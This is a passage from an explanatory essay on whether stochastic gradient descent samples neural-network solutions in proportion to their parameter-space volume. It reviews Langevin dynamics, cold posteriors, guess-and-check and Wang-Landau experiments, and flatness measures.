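The Bayesian estimate does not have this limit, because expectation propagation gives a value for any labelling, however improbable. For very improbable labellings, only SGD's frequency is missing. The agreement among common functions implies that SGD finds bad functions much less often than good ones, but Mingard and colleagues write that they "can only conjecture" that SGD's probabilities follow the same exponential decline across the whole range.

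If small volume protects against loophole solutions, those solutions lie in this unmeasured range. The experiment rules out a very large boost to any single labelling outside the shared set, because a function that SGD found once in every thousand runs, for example, would have appeared about a thousand times. It does not rule out a large combined boost to many rare functions. On MNIST with correct labels, about 23,000 of the million trainings ended outside the 913 shared functions, compared with about 400 of the million Bayesian draws. SGD therefore put considerably more probability on uncommon functions, even in the experiment with the best match. Nothing suggests that these labellings of digits were loopholes in any interesting sense, but the excess is a reason not to assume that small volume keeps SGD away from rare functions as strongly as it does random sampling.

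In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker model the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, under reasonable settings, any steady state SGD reaches locally is close to a tempered posterior adjusted for how accessible different weights are. A tempered posterior gives the data more or less influence than Bayes' rule does. If accessibility matters, SGD could find an easily reached function with a small volume more often than that volume predicts.

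Training more networks would not expose a loophole that labels all 100 test images correctly, because the experiment could not distinguish it from the intended solution. Exposing it would take test images on which the loophole and the intended rule disagree, as with the position rule for stars and moons. A commenter on the online essay *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks* made the related point that the match is unsurprising because the test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

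### Whether wide networks are a fair guide

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the paper, argued in the post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* that this kind of research matters for AI alignment because it could help predict how networks behave in new situations. A reviewer of the post applied the sampling picture to the optimisation of any system with more parameters than it needs. The picture fits the MNIST result with clean labels, but the label-noise experiment shows that it does not hold for every network trained by SGD.

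The main objection in the discussion of *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks* concerned feature learning, in which units inside a network come to respond to useful patterns. For instance, a trained image classifier may develop a unit that detects cars. An infinitely wide network sampled from its posterior cannot learn features, because conditioning on the data changes the distribution of the weights only in the last layer. The network has to fit the data by combining a huge number of random features. The commenter who raised the objection suspected that Gaussian processes match SGD on simple tasks but would fall behind on tasks where learned features help.

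Mingard replied that the Gaussian process is only a tool for estimating volumes, and that his claim is about random sampling, which also applies to finite networks. He also argued that learning features need not change which functions a network tends to find. One could draw all layers except the last at random, freeze them, and sample only the last layer. This, he said, would give the same posterior over functions as sampling the whole network, as long as one discards frozen layers that cannot fit the data. In his view, networks learn features mainly because narrow layers could not otherwise express the required function.

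This argument is incomplete for finite networks. Suppose that two settings of the early layers are equally likely at initialization, but one has more useful features, so 1 in 10 random last layers fits the data, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the other. Sampling whole networks favours the setting with useful features by 100 to 1. Freezing each setting and redrawing the last layer until it fits gives the two settings equal weight. The methods agree in the infinite-width limit, where all typical early layers are equally useful. The Gaussian process therefore cannot be used to determine whether SGD favours useful features as strongly as random sampling of a finite network can.

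The gap is likely to matter more for larger tasks. The MNIST network's hidden layers had 1,024 units, which made them wider than its 784-pixel input. Mingard noted that a standard network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, takes about 200,000 input values and has layers at least a hundred times narrower than that. He thought sampling by volume was a sensible default assumption for such networks, but said his methods would need major changes to test it. Another researcher in the discussion, who had also worked with Gaussian processes, agreed that the tasks studied so far were too small to justify confidence.

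Mingard said he would accept his own conclusion about feature learning only after a rigorous comparison between SGD and random sampling in the same finite network. Such a comparison can't use the infinite-width limit. It requires either sampling the finite network's posterior directly or drawing random weights until they fit the training data.

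## When noisy gradient descent samples in proportion to volume

The comparison Mingard asked for requires samples from the posterior of a finite network. In theory, Langevin dynamics, a method from the physics of particles jostled by heat, produces them. It changes gradient descent only by adding random noise of equal strength in every direction at each step.

### Why equal noise gives the posterior

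Let L(θ) be the total training loss plus the negative logarithm of the prior density. For a Gaussian prior, the second term is a penalty on large weights. One step of Langevin dynamics is

θ ← θ − h∇L(θ) + √(2hT) z

where h is a small step size, z holds an independent standard Gaussian number for each weight, and T is the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise.

Over a long run, the probability density of the weights settles to p(θ) ∝ e^(−L(θ)/T). With a single weight, descent carries probability downhill at the rate −L′p, while noise spreads it from higher to lower density at the rate −Tp′. At equilibrium these two flows cancel, so p′/p = −L′/T, and integrating gives p ∝ e^(−L/T). With many weights, the same balance holds in each direction because the noise is equally strong in each.

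At T = 1, this density is the prior density times e to the minus training loss, which is the Bayesian posterior. Two regions with the same training loss throughout therefore have probabilities proportional to their prior volumes. More generally, Smith and Le (2017) point out in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the chance of sampling from a minimum is proportional to the integral of the posterior over the bowl around it, so the bowl's depth and width both matter.

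### Batch noise as a temperature

SGD has noise of its own, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Smith and Le estimated the strength of this noise as g ≈ εN/B, where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. If the noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point in weight space, SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics with a temperature proportional to g.

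Smith and Le trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images and found that test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. As the formula predicts, the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate, over two orders of magnitude. The formula may also explain why multiplying both Adam's batch size and its learning rate by four barely changed the frequencies of the most common functions in the MNIST experiment of Mingard and colleagues. Smith and Le did not derive it for Adam, however. The noise scale therefore affects which solutions training finds, but a peak in accuracy is not evidence that SGD settles into the distribution e^(−L/T). Smith and Le also acknowledge that real batch noise varies with direction and with the weights.

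Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, analyzed SGD with a constant learning rate near a single minimum. They assumed that the batch noise is Gaussian and constant near the minimum, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is quadratic. If the average loss per example has curvature a in some direction, and the gradients of individual examples have variance c, then SGD with learning rate ε and batch size B settles into a distribution with variance εc/(2Ba) in that direction. The posterior variance given N examples is 1/(Na), so the two match when ε = 2B/(Nc). With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and c = 1, that learning rate is 0.004. A single learning rate can match the posterior variance in every direction only if c is the same in every direction.

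### A valley with unequal curvature

In a valley with L = ½(100x² + y²), the curvature is 100 across the valley and 1 along it. Langevin dynamics gives x a long-run variance of T/100 and y a long-run variance of T, matching the density e^(−L/T).

Now suppose that the variance of the noise is proportional to the curvature, so that it is 100 times as large in x as in y. The stronger noise in x cancels the stronger pull towards the minimum, so the weights have variance T in both directions. They spread ten times too far in x, the steep direction, and their average loss is 50.5T instead of T. Lowering the temperature can't fix this, because a temperature 100 times lower would correct x but leave y with a hundredth of its proper variance.

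Scherlis and Belrose say that real batch noise is stronger in more steeply curved directions, and this is one of their reasons for rejecting the strong version of the volume hypothesis. Gradient descent without noise does not sample from the posterior either. If starting points with variance 1 in each direction flow downhill without noise, then after 0.05 units of time the variance is about 0.000045 in the steep direction and 0.90 in the shallow one. The ratio is roughly 20,000, compared with 100 for the posterior, and it keeps growing.

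Mandt and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, multiplying each gradient by a suitably scaled inverse of the noise covariance matrix recovers the exact posterior. In the valley, this makes the steps in x 100 times shorter relative to those in y. For a network with a hundred million weights, the matrix would have 10¹⁶ entries, which makes the correction impractical. Adam and its relatives instead divide each weight's gradient by roughly the square root of its average squared gradient. By the same formula, this would give variances of T/10 and T, which is closer to the posterior but still wrong.

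### A line with two low-loss regions

The valley has only one minimum. To explain generalisation, it matters more how training divides its probability between regions that contain different solutions.

In a simple example, all the weight settings lie on a line of length 10, and the starting point is drawn uniformly. Noiseless descent from 6 of the 10 units leads to region A, which has a low-loss floor 1 unit long. Descent from the other 4 units leads to region B, whose floor is equally deep but 3 units long. Noiseless descent therefore ends in A 60 per cent of the time, whereas random draws that fit the data land there 25 per cent of the time, because A has one of the four units of low-loss floor.

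Langevin dynamics at a low temperature gives both answers, at different times. At first, most runs descend to the nearest floor, and about 60 per cent of them are in A. Much later, after the runs have crossed the barrier between the regions many times, the share in A approaches 25 per cent. A sampler's mixing time is how long it takes for its distribution to become nearly independent of its starting point.

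Mandt and colleagues note that the time to escape from a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. In the notation used here, it grows roughly as e^(ΔL/T), where ΔL is the height. L is summed over the training set, so a barrier that is low per example can still be impassable. A barrier of 0.01 per example over 50,000 examples has a height of 500, and at T = 1 the exponential factor is about 10²¹⁷. Scherlis and Belrose accept that Langevin sampling satisfies the strong hypothesis in principle, but only with "unrealistically long mixing times". Plain SGD may even stop moving, because if a network fits every example exactly under squared-error loss, the gradient on each example is zero and the batch noise disappears.

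Noisy gradient descent may not sample correctly even with unlimited time. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) show that the usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and that networks as simple as a stack of linear layers break this limit. For example, if the loss is w⁴/4 for a single weight w, gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 and no noise goes from w = 15 to −18.75, then to about 47, and the jumps keep growing. Hitchcock and Hoogland nevertheless found that Langevin-type samplers recover useful information about the neighbourhood of a minimum in models with up to about 100 million weights. Sampling one region well is therefore more feasible than dividing samples correctly among regions.

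### What the weaker versions require

The valley is evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis but not against Scherlis and Belrose's between-basin version. Their version relates only the total probability of a low-loss region to the prior volume of the neighbourhood that contains it.

On the line, the prediction depends on what "neighbourhood" means. If it means the whole basin of attraction, the prediction for A is 60 per cent. Noiseless descent satisfies this by definition, so we can learn little from the hypothesis about which solutions are common unless we can measure basins of attraction. If "neighbourhood" means the low-loss floor, the prediction is 25 per cent, and noiseless descent violates it.

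Scherlis and Belrose also offer a restricted hypothesis that tolerates some error. They split the log-odds of ending in one low-loss region instead of another into the log of the volume ratio plus the log of a density ratio, which measures how densely training fills each region relative to its volume. Under the restricted hypothesis, the volume term is larger than the density term. On the line, the volume term for A against B is ln(1/3), or about −1.10. Noiseless descent gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so the density term must be ln 4.5, or about 1.50. The density term is larger, so the restricted hypothesis fails too.

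High dimension alone does not remove this failure, even though volumes in a real network differ by so many powers of ten that a factor of 4.5 would hardly matter. Suppose a network has 100 weights, each with its own copy of the line, and its loss is the sum of the 100 separate losses. The region where every weight is on a B floor has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times the volume of the region where every weight is on an A floor. Noiseless descent still reaches the all-A region about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as often as the all-B region, because A's advantage in starting points also multiplies across the weights. Mingard and colleagues' informal argument for sampling by volume depends on large low-loss regions having large basins of attraction, which is plausible for many networks but is an empirical claim.

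### Diffusion through a porous landscape

Hennick and De Baerdemacker drop the assumption that minima are quadratic, because real networks have many directions in which the loss barely changes. In ordinary diffusion, a particle travels about ten times as far when given a hundred times as long. They find that network weights spread more slowly than this late in training. They derive a local steady state of the form e^(−γL/D), where L is now the average loss, γ is a constant and D acts as a temperature. D depends on the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the loss cutoff falls. To account for accessibility, D also depends on how fast SGD spreads into that volume.

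To test the prediction, they trained 500 copies of a small network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. They discarded runs that had not converged, grouped the remaining solutions into clusters, and compared the share of solutions in each cluster with the share under Langevin sampling. SGD ended in one cluster more often than the sampler did. After they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.009.

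This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the correction's length scale by checking which values made theory and experiment agree. They also started the Langevin sampler from solutions that SGD had found, so the test could easily miss a large region that SGD never reaches. Their other experiments, which include language models of up to 33 million weights, support the slow-diffusion picture but do not compare SGD with a posterior.

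The theory also replaces SGD's noise, which differs between directions, with a single number. The proof justifies this by making the learning rate small or the batch large, which shrinks the noise in all directions but leaves the ratio between directions unchanged. In the valley, that ratio keeps SGD from sampling the posterior. The theory assumes that SGD reaches an approximate steady state, and it does not cover Adam.

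### Sampling the posteriors of real networks

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) used a version of Langevin dynamics to sample weights for two practical networks: ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, and a network that classified film reviews. They averaged the predictions of the sampled networks (27 for ResNet-20) and compared the result with a single network trained by SGD.

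At T = 1, the true posterior, the averaged predictions were worse than those of the SGD network. Lower temperatures gave better predictions, which is called the "cold posterior" effect. On CIFAR-10, the averaged predictions were better than SGD's even at T = 10⁻⁴, and for film reviews the best T was between about 0.01 and 0.2. Setting T = 0.01 is equivalent to counting every training example 100 times and raising the prior to the 100th power.

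The result is a problem for the strong volume hypothesis. The cross-entropy loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual networks. If SGD networks were draws from the T = 1 posterior, averaging the predictions of such draws should do at least as well as a typical SGD network, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse. One reservation is that Wenzel and colleagues used a standard Gaussian prior, not the distribution that initialises the network. Under that prior, a typical random ResNet-20 assigned most images to the same few classes. However, changing the width of the Gaussian did not remove the poor performance at T = 1.

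Poor sampling could also have produced the effect. Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler with several diagnostics, varied the batch size, and compared the sampler with a more exact method on tiny networks. They concluded that sampling error was not the cause. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, revisited the question using that more exact method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes long moves through weight space. They computed every gradient from the entire training set, using hundreds of specialised processors. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), Izmailov and colleagues argued that the effect could be mainly an artefact of inaccurate sampling. Their method is exact only in the limit of infinitely long runs, so it still has the mixing problem.

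Later work found several possible causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors in its title on its own. Curation means selecting examples whose labels are clear, and augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that curation explains only part of the effect, and that priors fitted to data seem to weaken it in smaller models but strengthen it in larger ones. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* argues that the effect appears only when the posterior underfits, or does not fit the training data closely enough.

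If that is right, SGD may resemble a colder posterior, in which fit matters more relative to volume. Suppose one region has e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the prior volume of another, but its total training loss is 5 nats higher. At T = 1, the larger region is about 150 times as probable. If we apply T = 0.1 to the training loss and leave the prior alone, the smaller region is about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as probable. As T approaches zero, only the weights with the lowest loss remain, in proportion to their prior volume. Guess and check would produce the same distribution with a very strict standard of fit.

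## Drawing random weights until they fit the data

Guess and check draws random weights until a draw fits the training data, without using gradient descent. It samples the all-or-nothing posterior exactly, so it has no temperature to choose and no mixing time. If the networks it accepts do about as well on new data as networks trained with SGD, then volume alone could explain why networks generalise. If they do worse, SGD must also be helping networks generalise.

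### How many examples guess and check needs

The Boolean experiment showed that random draws favour simple functions, which is why guess and check might generalise. Suppose the labels come from a target function with prior volume p. The target fits any training set, so guess and check stops when it draws the target, if not earlier. Drawing the target takes 1/p draws on average, so the procedure chooses among only about 1/p candidates, however many functions the network can express. Pakman and colleagues trace this argument to Berchenko and to Buzaglo and colleagues, who both published it in 2024.

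A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). With 1/p candidates, the chance that any such function gets through is at most about e^(−εn)/p. Keeping this chance below δ requires

n ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a target with p = 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), an error of at most 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the sum is

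n ≥ (20 ln 2 + ln 20) / 0.1 ≈ (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.1 ≈ 169

or about 170 examples. The number of draws varies from run to run, but a calculation with volumes gives the same bound. The bad functions have a total prior volume of at most 1, and on average no more than e^(−εn) of it still fits after n examples, while the target always keeps its p.

The number of weights does not appear in the formula, and halving p adds only about 7 examples. A target with p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would need about 7,000 examples, but guess and check could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws to find it, which is far too many to be practical.

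The bound covers only errors on inputs from the same source as the training examples. A loophole solution that differs from the target on one input in a hundred fits all 170 training examples about 18 per cent of the time. When both the loophole solution and the target fit, guess and check is more likely to return the one with the larger volume in parameter space.

### The dispute over small training sets

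In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried guess and check on real images and reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, and trained it on between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Such experiments stay small because larger training sets take too many draws to fit. A function that labels at random fits 32 two-class examples with probability 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion, and fits 30 ten-class examples with probability 10⁻³⁰. Random networks can do better or worse than this, but the number of draws needed still rises exponentially with the number of examples.

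They also tested methods that can handle more data, such as Pattern Search, which doesn't compute a gradient but looks for changes to the weights that lower the loss. Those methods still move downhill, so their success doesn't show that volume is enough, and only guess and check tests that directly.

Teney and colleagues report that the guess-and-check result still holds when they replace cross-entropy loss with squared-error loss, but disappears when they use their architecture that has no bias towards simple functions. This supports the view that the result depends on a bias towards simple functions, and not only on drawing weights at random until they fit the data.

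The comparison with SGD held up less well. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that Chiang and colleagues had put SGD at a disadvantage by drawing its initial weights uniformly from −1 to 1. Weights that large produce large outputs. If the output for the right label exceeds the other output by 10, the loss on that example is ln(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.000045, and the gradient is about as small. So SGD practically stops soon after it fits the last training image. The usual remedy, Kaiming initialization, scales each layer's weights so that the outputs start at a moderate size. Guess and check doesn't benefit from this, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change the labels these networks predict.

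Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn from between −1 and 1, average accuracy on test images was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With proper initialization, SGD reached 96.3 per cent while guess and check hardly changed, which left guess and check with more than four times SGD's error rate.

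They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved nearly all of them on the test images. At least with so few examples, the good solutions that SGD reaches must therefore take up only a small share of the parameter volume that fits the training data.

A second objection concerned how Chiang and colleagues had compared losses. Scaling up the weights of a network that already fits the data can push its loss towards zero without changing the labels it predicts, so a fair comparison has to remove the effect of scale. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices. Peleg and Hein instead divided it by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input. At a given loss, guess and check appeared to improve with width under the first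 scaling and to get worse under the second. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which does not depend on which scaling is used.

Part of the accuracy gap may come from the all-or-nothing standard of fit. Guess and check accepts a network that barely gets an image right as readily as one that gets it right by a wide margin, whereas SGD ran for 60 epochs and widened the margins. A posterior based on cross-entropy would also give more weight to networks with wide margins, but by a factor of at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536, over 16 images, because each correct two-class label has a probability between 1/2 and 1. A colder posterior would favor wide margins more strongly. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that SGD samples from the all-or-nothing posterior, but it does not test every version of the Bayesian account.

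### Volumes too rare to sample

Physicists have methods for measuring volumes across many powers of ten, including those too small to find by direct draws. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one of them, the Wang-Landau algorithm, to networks with three or four hidden layers of six or eight units. The task was to tell apart the two arms of a spiral, given 40 points. Zhang estimated the volume at each combination of training loss and test accuracy, which gives the average test accuracy of a random network at a given training loss. This average was between 83 and 87 per cent, compared with 71 to 78 per cent for networks trained with Adam to the same loss.

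Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the work to four tasks, with training sets of 40 data points, 730 houses, 250 MNIST images and 2,500 CIFAR images. "Entropy" here means the logarithm of volume. In the version published in April 2026, they report that the high-volume networks generally did better than networks trained with SGD and similar methods, and that the advantage was larger in narrower networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, the advantage disappeared in one of the four tasks once the network was wide enough.

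These results support the claim that good solutions fill most of the volume of weights that fit the data. They are much less favourable to the claim that training samples solutions by volume. If it did, trained networks would perform as well as randomly drawn ones, but on Zhang's spiral they scored about ten points lower. Zhang describes the trained networks as out of equilibrium. Peleg and Hein, by contrast, found that SGD did better than volume predicts.

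### A walk that measures volume

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict. Guess and check had been feasible only with a few dozen examples, whereas Pakman's group considered the experiments of Yang and colleagues to have used many. To cover the range in between, they trained on 30, 300 and 600 images, split equally among the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

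They restricted each weight to +1 or −1 so that the possible settings of the weights could be counted. Their base network has a convolutional layer followed by two fully connected layers, with 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings, or roughly 10²²⁸⁶⁶. A deeper version with a second convolutional layer has 76,282 weights, and a version with twice as many hidden units has 151,862. They aimed to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

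The Wang-Landau algorithm does this by a random walk through the weight settings:

1. Start with the estimate g = 1 for every pair (A, Q), a count of zero visits to each pair, and an update factor f = e.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies. Pakman and colleagues usually flipped between three and nine.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
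4. Multiply the estimate g for the current pair by f and add one to its count of visits.
5. When the visits are spread almost evenly over the pairs, reset the counts, replace f by its square root, and continue. Stop once f is very close to 1.

At first the walk keeps landing on the most common pairs because most weight settings belong to them. Each visit raises the estimate for that pair and makes the walk less likely to return to it, so the walk moves towards rarer pairs. If one pair has a thousand times as many settings as another, the walk visits both equally often only when its estimate for the first is a thousand times its estimate for the second. So when the walk visits all pairs equally often, the estimates have the right ratios, and shrinking f then refines them.

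The method still takes a lot of computation, because every proposed change requires a test on all the training images and 10,000 test images. Pakman and colleagues divided the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk for each window on its own graphics processor, and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. They also limited the estimate to networks with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a band about ten points wide around the peak. Even so, the slowest run took 645 hours.

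The result for each network is a curve showing how much of the volume with no training errors lies at each test accuracy. The curves fall so quickly on both sides of the peak that random weights that fit the data will almost certainly give a test accuracy close to the peak.

### How the gap changes with more data

For comparison, Pakman and colleagues trained the same networks with BinaryConnect. This method keeps a real-valued copy of each weight for gradient descent to adjust, but uses only its sign to compute the network's output. They ran it with full-batch descent, which uses every training example at each step, and with small random batches. The table gives the test accuracy of each method minus that of random sampling, in percentage points.

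| Data and network | Full batch, 30 images | Full batch, 300 | Full batch, 600 | Small batches, 30 images | Small batches, 300 | Small batches, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
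| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Every gap shrinks between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, four of the twelve widen: both gaps for the deeper network on MNIST, and the small-batch gaps for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. These increases may be noise, since the accuracy of trained networks often varied by several points between runs. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent contributes most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

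A gap in percentage points can also shrink because both methods are approaching 100 per cent accuracy. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent at 30 images, 2.0 times as many at 300 and 2.2 times as many at 600, so by this measure gradient descent's advantage grows. The same ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4 on Fashion-MNIST, and it also falls on MNIST when random sampling is compared with small-batch descent. Whether the advantage is disappearing therefore depends on the task, the training method and the measure.

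The experiments used only three sizes of training set, the largest with 600 images, so they don't show what happens with far more data. From 300 to 600 images, the full-batch gap for the base network on MNIST fell by about a fifth. If it fell by a fifth with every further doubling, it would still be about 3 points at MNIST's full 60,000 images, which is more than the error rate of many ordinary networks. However, Mingard and colleagues' infinite-width estimate had random sampling slightly ahead of SGD at 10,000 images. That is consistent with a shrinking gap, but the estimate is for a different kind of network. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that networks with binary weights differ from the usual kind and that they did not set out to model large-scale training.

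The amount of data may not explain the original conflict either. Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiment had 250 training images, fewer than the 300 with which Pakman and colleagues found gradient descent clearly ahead, and Zhang's spiral had only 40 points. But Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had only 362 weights, which could take any value in a continuous range. The number of weights, their permitted values and the task all changed along with the amount of data, so any of them could account for part of the disagreement.

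### Width and depth

Width is a plausible candidate, since larger networks have more room for unhelpful solutions. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied its effect in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* using matrix factorization, where the model is a product of matrices and must recover an unknown matrix from partial information. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the matrices become wider, and that in this setting it does worse than gradient descent. They also proved that it gets better as the number of matrices grows.

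A two-by-two matrix shows why. Suppose we know that its first row is (1, 2) and its second row starts with 3. If the second row is a multiple of the first, the missing entry must be 6. If we write the matrix as the product of a 2 × k and a k × 2 matrix of random numbers, then with k = 1 one row is always a multiple of the other, so any draw that matches the three known entries also gives 6. With a large k, each entry is a sum of many random products, and by the central limit theorem the four entries behave almost like independent Gaussian numbers. Matching three of them then provides almost no information about the fourth. Depth has the opposite effect, because one direction dominates in a product of many random matrices of fixed width, so the rows are nearly proportional again.

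Experiments on neural networks show no consistent pattern. The table gives the effect of width and depth on the test accuracy of randomly sampled networks that fit the data.

| Work | Setting | Wider | Deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Spiral, 40 points | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes of images, up to 32 examples | About the same | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes of images, 30 to 600 examples, binary weights | Slightly better in five of six comparisons | Mixed |
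| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorization, by proof | Worse | Better |

Peleg and Hein's result on width is the most informative about the role of SGD. They tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network. Widening these networks barely changed the accuracy of guess and check or the probability that a random draw fits the data, but it clearly improved the accuracy of SGD. The benefit of extra width in these experiments must come from how SGD uses it. When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and generalised well, so good weights existed, but SGD did not find them when it had only a few examples.

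With more depth, a random draw was less likely to fit the data, and guess and check performed worse in every architecture. SGD also performed worse or performed about the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture. They expect deeper networks to do better with more data under either method, but guess and check is too slow to test this.

### Small networks inside large ones

The sample-size bound is useful only if the target has a reasonably large volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that it does whenever a small network can compute it. They consider a large ReLU network with D layers of W units, and draw its weights uniformly from all the settings within a bounded range that fit the data. If a smaller network with d layers of w units explains the labels, then with high probability the error of the random network is at most about

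wdWD / n

apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the number of inputs and outputs. Buzaglo and colleagues had proved a similar result for weights limited to a discrete set of values.

Madhow and Wang count the ways of embedding the small network in the large one. They copy its weights into w units of each layer and give every remaining unit such a negative bias that it always outputs zero. The weights leading out of these silent units can then take any value, because they only multiply zero. With w = 5 and W = 1,000, a million weights connect one layer to the next, and 995,000 of them are free. An exact copy would have no volume when weights are continuous, so Madhow and Wang let the copied weights vary slightly. This works as long as small changes to those weights barely affect the small network's output.

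For d = 2 and D = 10 the formula gives 100,000/n, so the bound is informative only with more than 100,000 examples, even ignoring the omitted factors. That is still far fewer than the roughly nine million weights between the hidden layers. The bound gets weaker as W or D grows. This doesn't conflict with the proof that depth helps in matrix factorization, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error.

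Madhow and Wang extend the result to training sets in which m of the labels are wrong and the network has to fit them anyway. The bound becomes roughly W(wD + m)d/n. In the same example, one wrong label in a thousand adds 2 to the bound, making it useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The true error may be much lower, since Mingard and colleagues' Bayesian sample still labelled most test images correctly when a fifth of its training labels were random. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic, and their theorem does not compare it with SGD.

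The construction favours any small network that fits the training labels, including one that computes a loophole. Each extra unit per layer that a solution needs constrains about W more weights in every layer, or about 10,000 in total in the example. If each of these weights must stay within a tenth of its range, a loophole that needs one unit fewer per layer than the intended solution has 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as much volume from copies of this kind. The proof counts only some of the weight settings that compute each function, so the others could change this ratio.

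## Why rescaling a network changes its flatness but not its function

Measuring volume directly can take hundreds of hours even for small networks. Measuring flatness takes much less computation because it requires only one trained network and the loss near its weights, and many researchers have used it as a stand-in for volume. This substitution is risky because the same function can have both flat and sharp minima.

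### Where the idea came from

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (*Flat Minima*, 1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the training error stays small and all the weight settings give almost the same function. They argued that a network in such a region has a short description because its weights can be specified less precisely. Specifying a weight to within a quarter of its allowed range takes 2 bits, while specifying it to within 1/1,024 of that range takes 10. By the principle of minimum description length, a model with a shorter description should do better on new data.

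Their training method penalised long descriptions. They tested it on 200 points, each with a 5 per cent chance of a wrong label. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced test errors 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate, while their method stayed within 0.25 points of it.

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues connected flatness to batch size. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing a tenth of the training data. The large batches reduced test accuracy in every network, by 0.2 to 5.3 points. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the trained weights for the largest rise in loss. For one CIFAR-10 network, the sharpness was about 9 after small-batch training and 925 after large-batch training. They suggested that the noise in small batches pushes the weights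 out of sharp minima. However, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, cites later work that attributed the accuracy gap to too few weight updates and closed it by adjusting the number of updates.

### From curvature to volume

Researchers usually measure flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope of the loss along one weight changes as that weight or another changes. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Researchers often summarize them by the largest eigenvalue or by their sum, the trace.

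If the loss is quadratic near a minimum, moving a distance s in a direction with curvature λ raises it by ½λs². The region where the loss has risen by less than ε extends √(2ε/λ) in that direction, so its volume is proportional to

1 / √(λ₁λ₂…λₙ)

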